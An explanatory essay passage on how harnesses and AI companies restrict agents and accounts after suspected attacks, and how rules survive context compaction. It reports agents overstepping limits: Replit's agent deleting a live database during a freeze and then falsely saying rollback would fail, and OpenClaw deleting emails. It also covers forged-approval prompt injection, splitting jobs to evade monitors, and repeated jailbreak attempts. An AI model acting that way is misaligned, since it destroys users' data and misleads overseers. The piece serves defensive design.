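The office assistant might receive an email with a forged approval from the legal department, which leads the harness to set a latch on outside mail. An administrator notified of the email could confirm that it is a forgery, remove it, and then sign a release for outside mail with a key that the assistant cannot use. As with the manual reset of a machine, the release should not send the mail held in the meantime. Any other restrictions stay in place.

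A narrow release requires the software to store each event separately, not just a single score. Suppose the session has produced evidence scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and the administrator finds that the first was a false alarm. The score should drop to 0.6, but the formula keeps only the larger number, so the software would otherwise have no record of the 0.6.

Somebody also has to review the release requests. If 39 percent of harmless sessions end in a false lock, 1,000 such sessions a day produce about 390 requests. At five minutes each, that is 33 hours of work a day, and overloaded reviewers will start approving requests unread. If the error rate were a tenth as high, there would be about 49 requests, or four hours of work. A company that cannot staff these reviews would be better off with a lock that seldom sets, or with no lock at all.

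Lin and colleagues avoid the staffing problem by letting restrictions lift automatically. Their system lowers an agent's access to tools after signs of an attack, in up to five levels, and restores it after a safe period. A false alarm still restricts the agent for a while, but no one has to intervene to restore access. An attacker who stays quiet long enough also regains access. The full system reduced successful attacks by about 42 percent on average compared with an unprotected agent, but that figure does not isolate the effect of automatic recovery.

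### How OpenAI restricts security work and restores access

AI companies face the same decisions with far more users. Cybersecurity is a hard case because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which the user could be making in order to fix the code or to break into a system.

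OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a monitor for prompts, tool calls and answers that the company introduced with the coding model in February. Based on the results, OpenAI could send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model. It also recorded strikes against accounts and had experts review serious cases. Users who frequently did high-risk security work had to verify their identity to keep the advanced functions.

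On a set of deliberately difficult test cases, only 37.1 percent of the prompts and 24.1 percent of the answers that the monitor flagged belonged to the high-risk categories. OpenAI had accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous cases, but the monitor still missed 22 percent of the dangerous prompts. Ordinary traffic contains easier cases but also a much smaller share of dangerous ones, so these figures do not show how many real users it wrongly flagged. When a detector makes this many mistakes, sending the request to a weaker model is more sensible than a latch, because a wrongly flagged user still gets an answer. If the product announces the switch, the user also knows to check that answer more carefully.

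By June 2026, part of the system worked much like a fading score. According to an OpenAI help article, a high volume of recent risky requests could lead to extra checks on every request from an account, even those on unrelated subjects. The checks slowed answers and ended automatically after a period without risky activity, but new risky requests extended the period. Users who did not want to wait could retry with a weaker model.

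A late July version of OpenAI's article *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes only checks on individual requests. That looks like a move away from account-level checks, but the article does not say that they have ended. OpenAI also still restricts accounts in other ways. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September, OpenAI's model Astra refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

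As of late November 2026, OpenAI applies restrictions to both individual requests and accounts. Its *Cybersecurity checks* sets out the rules for companies that build its models into their own software. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may revoke a customer's access to its specialized cybersecurity models for seven days, and the customer can appeal to regain access sooner. OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests from customers whose data it does not retain.

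If a customer sends OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI may revoke access for only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organization may lose access, so one security engineer's flagged requests could affect everyone in a firm with 2,000 employees. OpenAI's guide to safety checks also describes blocking a user's identifier from all future GPT-5 requests after a high-confidence violation. This stricter measure is a latch, unlike the seven-day revocation.

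### Identity checks as a release

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak, with two tiers, Blue and Red. When OpenAI introduced the tiers in August, CyberScoop reported that the company recommended Blue as the starting point for most defenders and meant Red for more advanced attack testing. To get Blue, an individual now needs a paid plan, extra account security, a physical security key and a successful identity check. Approval reduces refusals on some models, but the system may still block a request, slow it down or send it to a fallback model, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide.

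An identity check establishes who is asking but not whether a particular request was harmless, so it is most useful for people whose legitimate work keeps setting off the detector, such as the researchers the three-alarm rule locked out. For a student flagged once by accident, a restriction that ends by itself would be better because an identity check is a lot of trouble.

The release procedure can also produce false locks. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue accounts. It apologized and told users to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff cannot override a verification decision. This protects against impostors who might talk an employee into an exception, but it leaves genuine users with little recourse when the process fails.

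With Astra, OpenAI also lets some users release a restriction themselves. A second monitor looks for signs that the agent is doing something unauthorized and can pause its work. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the agent continues. In software that other companies build on the model, the task stops. Asking the user is reasonable when the agent is under suspicion, but if the user were under suspicion, the same review would let them decide whether to lift the restriction.

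### Choosing between a latch, a fading score and a check on each request

The table compares the three designs using the figures from the examples. It assumes that every false alarm has a strength of 0.8, which closes a fading gate for two turns.

| | Check on each request | Fading score | Latch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless turns lost per 100, with false alarms on 0.5% of turns | 0.5 | 1 | 21.5 |
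| When a patient attacker can try again | At the next request | After 2 quiet iterations | When someone releases it |
| What a user must do after a false alarm | Nothing | Wait | Ask for a release |
| In a new chat | Still applies | Score may be missing | Latch may be missing |

The last row contains the best argument for checking each request separately. The check stores nothing between requests, so a new chat, a restart or a copy of the agent doesn't weaken it as long as every request passes through it. Harmless work also continues right after a block. When the danger is visible in the request, as with a confidential file addressed to an outsider, a record of earlier requests adds little.

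However, such a check lets attackers try as often as they like. Wu and colleagues calculate that a defence which stops 95 percent of attacks is more likely than not to fail at least once in 14 independent attempts. Attempts are often not independent, because a filter that blocks a text once may block it every time. In one of their tests, attacks on an agent with only the inner defences succeeded in 2.9 percent of runs with five iterations and 6.2 percent of runs with either ten or 20.

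Repeated attempts can still get past safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, attacked GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards for about ten hours. According to OpenAI, it found a method that succeeded on 77.8 percent of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts per request. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of 0.75 percent would produce that figure. Under that assumption, locking the account after five attempts would reduce the overall success rate to less than 4 percent, provided that the attacker could not just open another account.

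An attacker can also try to evade a monitor by splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking parts. Wu and colleagues prove that if a monitor receives identical observations during an attack and during honest work, it will raise alarms equally often in both cases, however capable it is. A longer memory of the same observations does not help. Detecting the attack requires additional evidence, such as a record that the operator has already rejected this job.

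A fading score suits uncertain evidence about people. Someone's suspicious requests this morning matter this afternoon but much less next month, and a false alarm clears without an appeal. For accounts that people keep for years, some fading is almost unavoidable. With false alarms on 0.5 percent of turns, a harmless user collects about 50 of them in 10,000 turns, so strikes that never expired would eventually lock out every regular user. The phone trial also showed that waiting is an obstacle for many people.

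A latch is most justified when the opponent loses nothing by waiting and a single action would do most of the damage. An agent with access to a confidential file meets both conditions. A score that fades over time would give it a new chance after every short wait, while a latch gives it none until a person has reviewed the case. The latch is worth having only if a person chooses its trigger or a rule can determine it, and somebody is on duty to release it.

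These designs can be combined, as LoopHarness already does with a fading score and a latch. The office assistant's harness could check the recipients of every outgoing message. It could also keep a fading score for suspicious text in incoming mail and send all drafts to the review page while the score is high. A forged approval could set a latch that blocks mail about the deal named in the forgery, which would protect the takeover documents. The latch should not block all outside mail, because any outsider could then stop the whole company's correspondence with a single email.

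## Keeping the lock outside the model's context

The easiest place to keep a rule is the conversation, but as the office example showed, a rule kept there is not strictly a latch, because it works only while it is in the model's context and the model follows it. Two well-known incidents illustrate these two failures.

### A code freeze and a request to wait

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building and running apps. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to stop all changes to the live system. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data by hand.

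These accounts give no sign that the freeze had dropped out of the agent's context. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted violating explicit instructions and said it had panicked. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but whatever the reason, the freeze was only an instruction not to touch the database, and the agent still had the access to delete it. According to SaaStr, enforcing a true freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture".

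Replit responded by changing the agent's access. Its chief executive announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, and according to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read the production database through a copy but can't change it. Users can still edit the data by hand. But the agent can affect the production database indirectly. If it changes the structure of the development database, for example by deleting a table, Replit makes the same change to the production database when the user publishes the app, so someone who publishes without checking could still lose a table.

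The second incident, in February 2026, involved Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she explains that this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., Yue sent three messages from her phone telling it to stop. When they had no effect, she ran to the computer and shut the agent down.

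The reports differ on how many emails Yue lost. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that she lost her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the number in the hundreds. The explanation also comes from Yue herself. She had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but said she might have missed one.

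Compaction doesn't explain why the stop messages failed, since they were new. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". If they were right, her longer messages may have reached the model only as more text to interpret. An emergency stop that depends on exact wording is poorly designed, because people in a hurry type whatever comes to mind.

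### How the office assistant loses its ban

The office assistant can lose its ban on outside mail in the two o'clock compaction, the same way OpenClaw lost Yue's instruction. Suppose that its model can read 128,000 tokens (mostly words or parts of words) at once and that the harness compacts the conversation at 80 percent of this, or 102,400 tokens. The model writes a 400-word summary of the supplier's latest offer, the three finished drafts and the next step, which is to finalize the reply. It leaves out the ten o'clock rule, which is about a dozen tokens long and has played no part in the work since. When the employee types "carry on", the model finalizes the reply and sends it, because it has a tool for sending mail and no longer has a reason to wait.

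Nobody lifted the ban. A model rewrote the only copy that mattered while doing something else.

### What agents do once the rule is gone

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often this happens. Each test began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company or a $100 limit on purchases. Harmless work followed, then a request the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Software checked the resulting tool call, for example by looking at the recipient's address, but never carried it out.

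When the full context included the rule, none of the seven models broke it. After one compaction, they broke it 30 percent of the time, with rates from 0 percent for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The study's 1,323 episodes cover seven conditions, so the 30 percent figure is based on 189 of them. Models that never received the rule did what it forbade 47 percent of the time, so compaction undid nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect.

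For five of the models, Chen had another model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in 0 percent of cases where the summary kept it and 38 percent of cases where the summary dropped it. An experiment with GLM-5.1 makes it very likely that losing the rule caused the violations. The model broke the rule 60 percent of the time when given a summary without it, but never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. It also never broke the rule in a long, uncompacted conversation, so length alone did not cause the violations.

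How often agents broke the rules depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. Three agents working from GLM-5.1's summaries broke the rules in 7 to 13 percent of cases. GLM-5.1 itself broke them in 53 percent of cases when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries. So if a company tests its agent thoroughly and later switches to a cheaper model for the summaries, it hasn't tested the combination it now uses.

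Violations rose most for rules specific to an organization, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models refuse many requests that break general norms without being told to, so losing the written rule changes little. But a model can't know from training that a particular company bans outside email this week, and violations of that rule rose by 62 points. A developer who tests compaction only with obviously dangerous requests would probably miss the problem.

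The rule's location also mattered. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions from the developer that the harness left out of compaction. They rose by 50 points when a user gave the rule in the conversation, by 45 when it came from the agent's stored memory and by 33 when it came from a tool's output. Unfortunately, the employee at ten in the morning can usually put a rule only in the conversation.

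These figures depend heavily on how much the harness compresses. Chen deliberately set tight limits on summary length. With a 300-word limit, 88 percent of rules survived and agents broke them 7 percent of the time; at 15 words, 23 percent survived and violations rose to 28 percent. The 30 percent figure is therefore not a forecast for a harness that writes longer summaries. But the problem also appeared with ready-made software. With the summarizer from LangMem, a memory library for agents, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95 percent of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70 percent.

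*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated Yue's situation with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent reviewed an inbox under the instruction not to act until told to. After compaction, a scripted message asked it to continue but did not authorize any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 sessions it deleted emails without approval afterwards. The summary had lost the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37 percent, close to Chen's 38 percent). It also deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the rule.

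The researchers then repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. One reason may be that a summary can change the task as well as drop the rule. In the session that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional mail and spam. Repeating the rule leaves the agent with two conflicting instructions, and it sometimes follows the wrong one.

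### How many rules survive a summary

Wang and colleagues also built a larger test, ConPACT, to measure how many instructions of this kind survive compaction. They inserted constraints into conversations of about 100,000 tokens and had various programs compact the conversations. On average, only 17 percent of the constraints survived. Of a separate set of 126 constraints that people had written in real software projects, no method kept more than 28.6 percent.

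Telling the agent that a constraint was important, or that it applied for the rest of the session, made the constraint more likely to survive summarization. But in conversations with a lot of tool use, even the best combination of wording and open-model summarizer kept only 38 percent of constraints.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) gives a more favourable picture overall. Of 269 user constraints from 44 real coding sessions, 81 percent survived the next summary. But agents lost 36 percent of the constraints about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone, compared with only 6 percent of those that described a feature to build.

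The same study tested several leading models of early 2026 on long tasks that involved rebuilding a computer program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the harness explicitly prompted the models to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and never all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

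Each summary is based on the one before, so a lost rule rarely comes back. After ten summaries, 36 percent of the rules were left, compared with the 3 percent or so that would be left if every summary dropped each remaining rule with the same probability as the first. A rule that survives the first summary therefore seems fairly likely to survive the next. Part of the later decline may also come from the mix of models, because Claude compacted less often and so contributed fewer runs with ten or more summaries.

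| Study | What it counted | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Episodes in which the agent broke the rule | One very short summary | 30% |
| Wang and colleagues, ConPACT | Constraints still in the summary | Mostly smaller open models, constraint usually stated once at the start | 17% |
| Salle and colleagues, long tasks | Rules missing from the summary, out of three | Leading models, repeated compaction | 0.92 at first, 1.93 by the tenth |
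| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | Constraints still in the next summary | Users of Claude Code | 81% |

The first two results agree better than they seem to, because Chen counted broken rules, and an agent that has lost a rule doesn't always break it. The rule survived in 22 percent of the summaries that Chen had judged, not far from ConPACT's 17 percent. Those summaries included some with planted text meant to get the rule removed.

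The gap between 17 and 81 percent has several likely causes. The real sessions used stronger models, and over a third of their constraints described features, which a summary has to mention anyway for the work to continue. ConPACT often reached the required length by joining separate conversations on similar topics, about 128 per test in the chat version. A summarizer might have treated a rule from the first conversation as no longer applying to the later ones.

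The 37 percent loss among rules about what to leave alone is the most relevant figure for a ban on outside mail. It comes from a small sample of programmers' sessions, so it is only a rough guide, but losing a safety rule in one compaction out of three would be unacceptable in an office. The company might not notice the loss, because an agent can forget a prohibition and still do its job well. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, among the models that compacted regularly, the two with the largest context windows scored about as well on their tasks when the harness compacted more often.

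### Pinning the rule

The obvious fix is to store the rule where the summarizer can't change it. With pinning, the harness stores the exact wording separately and puts it back into the context after every compaction. In Chen's main test, this brought violations back to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens per compaction. It did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99 percent of permitted actions, compared with 90 percent when the rule was just part of the conversation.

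The harness first has to identify which sentences to pin. Wang and colleagues used a small language model that reads only the user's messages and adds any constraint it finds to a list. Because the model never reads emails or web pages, an outsider can't use them to add a false rule to the list. The list captured 90 to 95 percent of constraints, depending on the type of conversation. A switch labelled "no outside mail" would avoid the risk of missing a constraint.

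Pinning also protects against outsiders who try to get a rule deleted, because a pinned rule returns even if the summary omits it. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent, for instance by emailing it, can try to influence what the summary leaves out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to Chen's standard version of this attack, but the most successful of several variants Chen tried produced violations in 65 percent of cases.

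Pinning the rules doesn't guarantee that the model obeys them. Chen planted text in the recent part of the conversation, written to look like an official operator update replacing the pinned rules. Violations rose from zero to 17 percent. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rules only reduced violations to 10 percent. Because the model can't reliably distinguish a forged update in its context from a genuine one, Chen concludes that real updates have to arrive through a separate channel.

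### Instruction files and the controls behind them

Many developers write their rules in an instruction file, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads into the model's context. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that harnesses treat such files as advice, and cites a finding that 84 to 96 percent of the security rules in them have no matching control in the harness.

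*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files. A language model picked out 870 security rules and compared them with Claude Code's controls, and two security practitioners checked a sample. By a generous standard, the model matched about 16 percent of the rules to a control. When the practitioners required the control to cover the whole rule, including any conditions, the share fell to 4.4 percent.

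A developer who writes "do not run rails credentials" can have Claude Code block that exact command. The built-in controls can't enforce "never commit secrets or tokens" in the same way, because they can recognize commands and file locations but can't tell whether a file contains a password. Both rules look equally firm in the file where the developer writes them, and the developer gets no sign of which one the software can enforce. Yan suggests that tools should show this next to each rule.

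Yan asked whether Claude Code had a suitable control that needed no extra programming, so the 84 to 96 percent figure is not the share of these rules that go unenforced. A team may well have written its own check where Claude Code has no such control, and a developer may never have switched on a control that does exist. The method also found only about two-thirds of the security rules in the files, and the result applies to one product in August 2026.

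The designer of a latch needs to know whether software can decide if an action breaks the rule. Software can check "send nothing outside the company" by comparing the recipient's address with a list of company domains, but it can't check "send nothing confidential", which takes judgement. The company could replace that second rule with a cruder one, such as no attachments from the takeover folder. This would block harmless files saved in that folder and miss a secret typed into the body of a message, but it would hold regardless of what had entered or dropped out of the model's context.

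### Four places to keep the rule

A ban on outside mail can be a sentence in the conversation, a pinned sentence, a value that the harness stores and checks, or a restriction on the mail server.

| Where the rule is | What can erase it | What can defeat it while it is still there |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Compaction, or starting a new chat | The model misreads or disregards it, or believes a forged update |
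| Pinned text | Anyone or anything that can edit the pinned list, or a session that starts without it | The same |
| Harness state | Anyone or anything that can write to the store, or a restart that doesn't reload it | A route to the mail server that the harness doesn't check |
| Permission on the mail server | A mail administrator, or someone with an administrator's password | Another account that can still send outside mail |

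The step from the second row to the third matters most, because from the third row on, enforcement does not depend on how the model interprets the rule. The harness discards the message even if the model treats the ban as over. Shah and Kathrotia argue that a harness should keep approvals and similar records in a store that the agent cannot modify. OpenClaw's repair after the deletion does not meet this standard. The agent wrote Yue's rule into its own memory file, which survives compaction, but the agent can edit that file, and the rule is still text that the model has to interpret.

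A setting stored in the harness can still fail. The software must check it before every message; in LoopHarness, the latch was useless without the component that acted on it. The check must also cover every way the assistant can send a message. Blocking its official mail tool achieves little if it can run commands on a computer that has a mail program. The setting can also be missing from restored checkpoints and sub-agents.

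A restriction on the mail server covers all these routes if the assistant has its own account. If it sends mail through the employee's account, the server can't distinguish its messages from the employee's, and the company would have to block both or neither. With a separate account limited to company addresses, the assistant can't write to clients from any chat or copy it is running in, while the employee still can. Replit's new database permissions work the same way.

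This strength makes the server inconvenient for short-lived rules. The employee who wants protection during one angry afternoon would have to ask an administrator to impose the restriction and again to lift it. Harness state with a delayed release suits that case better, since the employee won't search for unguarded routes through the assistant's software. The takeover ban belongs on the server because it has to hold for weeks against planted instructions.

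In either case, the sentence is also worth pinning, because an agent that doesn't know about the ban will write messages it can't send. After a few unexplained failures, it may start looking for another way to deliver them.

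## Making the lock survive a new chat, an edited message or a new account

Whether a lock on one chat is enough depends on what the lock is for.

### Chats that Claude ends

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation in its consumer apps. Once Claude has done so, the user can never send another message at the end of that chat. This latch applies only to that chat. The user's other chats continue as before, and the notice announcing the ending includes a button for starting a new one.

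Claude is supposed to end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic also directs Claude not to end a chat when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, since doing so could cut that person off from help.

Anthropic let Claude end chats mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare. In pre-release tests, Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and what the company calls "apparent distress" with users who kept asking for harmful content. It also tended to end such chats in simulations when it could. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether Claude's interests matter morally, and describes the exit as a precaution with little downside in case they do.

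For that purpose, ending one chat may be enough, because it lets Claude leave that exchange whatever the user does next. Suppose Claude ends a chat after five abusive messages. A user who wants to send 100 must now open 20 chats. Most people who are just angry will probably give up long before that, but a determined user will not, so the feature would fail if its aim were to keep that user away from Claude.

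An article in Lawfare objects to Claude's ability to end conversations on the same welfare grounds used to justify it. It argues that if instances of Claude have interests, the ability to end a conversation is also potentially an ability to kill themselves. This depends on whether any such interests belong to the single conversation or to the model behind all of them. Anyone who accepts the objection would want fewer endings, and extending the lock to new chats or accounts would not address that.

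Anthropic still relies on the feature. Its usage policy has banned "sustained and needless" cruelty toward its models since 12 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the company as limiting the rule to extreme cases with no discernible purpose. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), ending the chat remains the primary response on Claude.ai and in Claude Code. The EconoTimes article describes the feature by product, so it does not show which current models have it.

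Sood (2026) notes in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the new wording does not mention banning users. However, a general clause in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company warn anyone it suspects of a violation, or limit, suspend or terminate their access, so it could restrict the account of someone who opens one abusive chat after another. The policy also forbids using a different account to get around a ban, but Anthropic can enforce this only if it recognizes the banned person.

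### Edited messages and branches

A user whose chat Claude has ended can also edit an earlier message and continue from there in a new branch. Anthropic allows this so that people don't lose long conversations. For example, a student might work on a thesis with Claude for 55 turns and then insult it for five. Branching from turn 55 recovers the work without the insults, but the student could insult Claude again at turn 56.

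ChatGPT has had a similar function since September 2025. It copies the conversation up to a chosen message into a new chat and leaves the original intact (Ars Technica, *ChatGPT’s new branching feature is a good reminder*, 2025).

Branching can remove a latch by accident, much as restoring an old checkpoint can. If the office assistant's employee branches from a message written at 9:50, the copied text lacks the ten o'clock ban on outside mail. If the harness stored the latch under the old chat's identifier, the branch starts without that as well. To prevent this, the harness has to give every branch the latest state of the chat it came from, even if the user branches from a point before the trigger:

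state of new branch = current state of original chat

This rule would also close every branch of a chat that Claude has ended, and the student would lose the thesis. It works better for a latch that blocks one function. The employee could keep drafting letters in a new branch, with outside mail still off.

A restriction may not need to carry over if the software checks every request anyway. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes a safety check that blocks certain risky requests to Claude Fable, the company's most capable public model line. A less capable Opus model answers instead, and the chat stays on Opus afterwards. The user can switch back to Fable at any time, so staying on Opus is only a default, and the protection comes from the check.

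Because such a check covers all of the model's input, including memory saved from earlier chats, old text could also trigger a switch in a new chat where the user has typed nothing risky.

### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode applies to the whole account. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presents it as extra protection against prompt injection for people such as executives and security teams. OpenAI introduced it for organizations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June. The mode limits ChatGPT to cached copies of web pages, stops it from downloading files, and turns off agent mode and deep research. These limits make it harder for an attacker to use planted text to extract private data, but planted text can still get in and distort an answer.

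OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* explains that a personal user can switch the mode off for one chat while the account setting stays on for the others. Starting a new chat therefore restores the protection, and a user who forgets to switch the mode back on leaves only that one chat exposed. After Claude ends a chat, by contrast, starting a new one removes the restriction.

An easy off switch is reasonable here because the attacker, who plants text in a web page, cannot operate the user's menu. The planted text might still lead ChatGPT to suggest turning the mode off, so the menu should explain the risk when the user goes to do so. But an employee who wants the mode to guard against their own temper in the evening could turn it off just as easily, which would make it a weak commitment device.

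Companies and schools with managed workspaces can take the choice away from their members. An administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people to it. If another role allows something that the Lockdown role restricts, the restriction still applies, and a workspace owner has to remove the person from the Lockdown role to restore access. The lawyers in the takeover example could use this control, but they would also have to check which apps are permitted, because Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every app in a managed workspace. If an administrator has left a mail app enabled with permission to send, the assistant may still be able to send email.

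Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex has its own network setting, which OpenAI labels "Elevated Risk". Someone who turns on Lockdown Mode for their account and then opens confidential files in Codex may expect network protection that the mode doesn't provide. The switch should therefore list the products it covers, because "account" is too vague.

### Teen accounts

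Teenagers may have years to get around a restriction they did not choose. One of ChatGPT's protections for them is a setting that makes it more cautious about subjects such as graphic violence, sexual roleplay and unhealthy dieting. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* explains that the setting is on by default in teen accounts and the teenager cannot turn it off. A parent with a linked account may be able to turn it off, and a school or other workspace can lock the setting for its members.

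ChatGPT also estimates users' ages and can apply the teen protections even to someone who has entered an adult's date of birth. An adult mistaken for a teenager has to verify their age to remove the protections. When the system identifies an account holder as 18 or older, it turns the content setting off and ends any link to a parent, so a child mistaken for an adult would lose several protections at once.

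Changes to this setting sometimes apply only to new chats, which leaves old chats as a way around the lock. If a parent turns the setting on at six o'clock, a teenager may be able to continue under the old rules in a chat started at five. It would be safer to apply a stricter setting to all chats at once and a looser one only to new chats.

The controls that parents set work only while the accounts are linked, and OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* states that either the parent or the teenager can remove the link. *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*, from the security company Malwarebytes, calls an unlinked account the simplest loophole. Without the link, age prediction may still recognize the user as a minor and apply the default protections, but quiet hours and alerts to parents no longer work. Signing out would also bypass these controls, since they apply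 only to the linked account.

Independent testers found the earlier protections weak. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reported that in 2025 people could sign up just by entering a birthdate that made them at least 13. OpenAI then introduced parental controls. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls* examined them with a simulated teen account and found gaps in how ChatGPT established age and delays in enforcement. Malwarebytes quotes the testers' November 2025 conclusion that the protections were "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content".

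OpenAI has since added age prediction, so that verdict doesn't show how well the current system resists circumvention. A new account probably gives the system little behaviour to judge by, so testing a second account would be particularly useful. Common Sense Media, which rates media for families, says in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls fail to help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. Protections that start automatically avoid this problem but sometimes restrict adults.

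Parents can also do things that software cannot. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents when it bans their teenager's linked account for violent activity. The ban applies only to that account, but a parent who knows about it can talk to the child and watch for a new account.

### Notes that carry over between chats

A chatbot can carry a warning from one chat to another without locking anything. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious danger. For example, a user may hint in one chat at wanting to hurt someone, then ask a question in another chat that seems harmless on its own. With the note, ChatGPT can connect the two and may then try to calm the user, withhold details or suggest a safer alternative.

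A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, which it does not specify, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental health experts advised on when to create a note and how long it should influence answers. As of May 2026, the work covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI was considering similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

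These notes remain when the user opens a new chat, but they are not latches, because they expire and their effect depends on how the model interprets them. They also suit the subject better than a lock would, since a person in a crisis can still talk to ChatGPT.

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult internal tests made up of related conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, safe-response performance improved by 52 percent in cases of harm to others and by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm. These figures measure improvement on the tests, not the percentage of dangerous conversations that ChatGPT now handles safely. OpenAI had also trained the model to use such context more carefully, so the notes may not account for all of the improvement.

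The announcement gives no starting rates. If 52 percent is a relative increase, the earlier rate of safe responses was at most 66 percent, since anything higher would now exceed 100. A rate of 40 percent, for example, would have risen to 61. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 48 percent. Either way, ChatGPT failed at least a third of these hard harm-to-others tests before the change, and it may still fail many of them.

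In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters because a factual error in a note can influence later chats that are otherwise unproblematic. In everyday conversations, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes.

### What a wider scope costs

Each wider scope closes some ways around a lock, but the service has to know more about the user.

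| Scope | Easiest ways around it | What the service has to keep | What a false lock blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chat | New chat, or a branch that does not inherit the lock | A value for that chat | One conversation |
| One account | Second account, or a product that the setting does not cover | A value for the account | All of the user's work on the covered products |
| One person | Someone else's login, or another company's chatbot | A way to recognize the person across accounts | All of the person's access to the service |

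The privacy objection is strongest when a detector sets the lock or writes a note. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. If they know the service will record signs of suicidal thoughts, some will leave those thoughts out and get worse help. A note also condenses remarks scattered over weeks into a few lines, which would make it more damaging if it leaked.

The size of this problem depends on how long the service keeps the notes. Suppose a service has a million users, and 1,000 of them are in real danger in a given month. Its detector writes notes about 900 of these and mistakenly about 0.5 percent of everyone else. That makes about 5,900 notes, about 5,000 of them on people who were never in danger. The service holds about 5,900 notes at a time if it deletes them after a month, but about 71,000 if it keeps them for a year and the detector flags different people each month.

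OpenAI's limits on its safety summaries partly address the objection. A short note about a rare danger, which expires and serves no other purpose, exposes less than a general memory of everything the user has said. The note also adds little new information if the service still has the original chats, though this argument is weaker for someone who has deleted them and expects the service to have forgotten them. Users could judge these protections better if the service stated how long it keeps a note and let them correct it.

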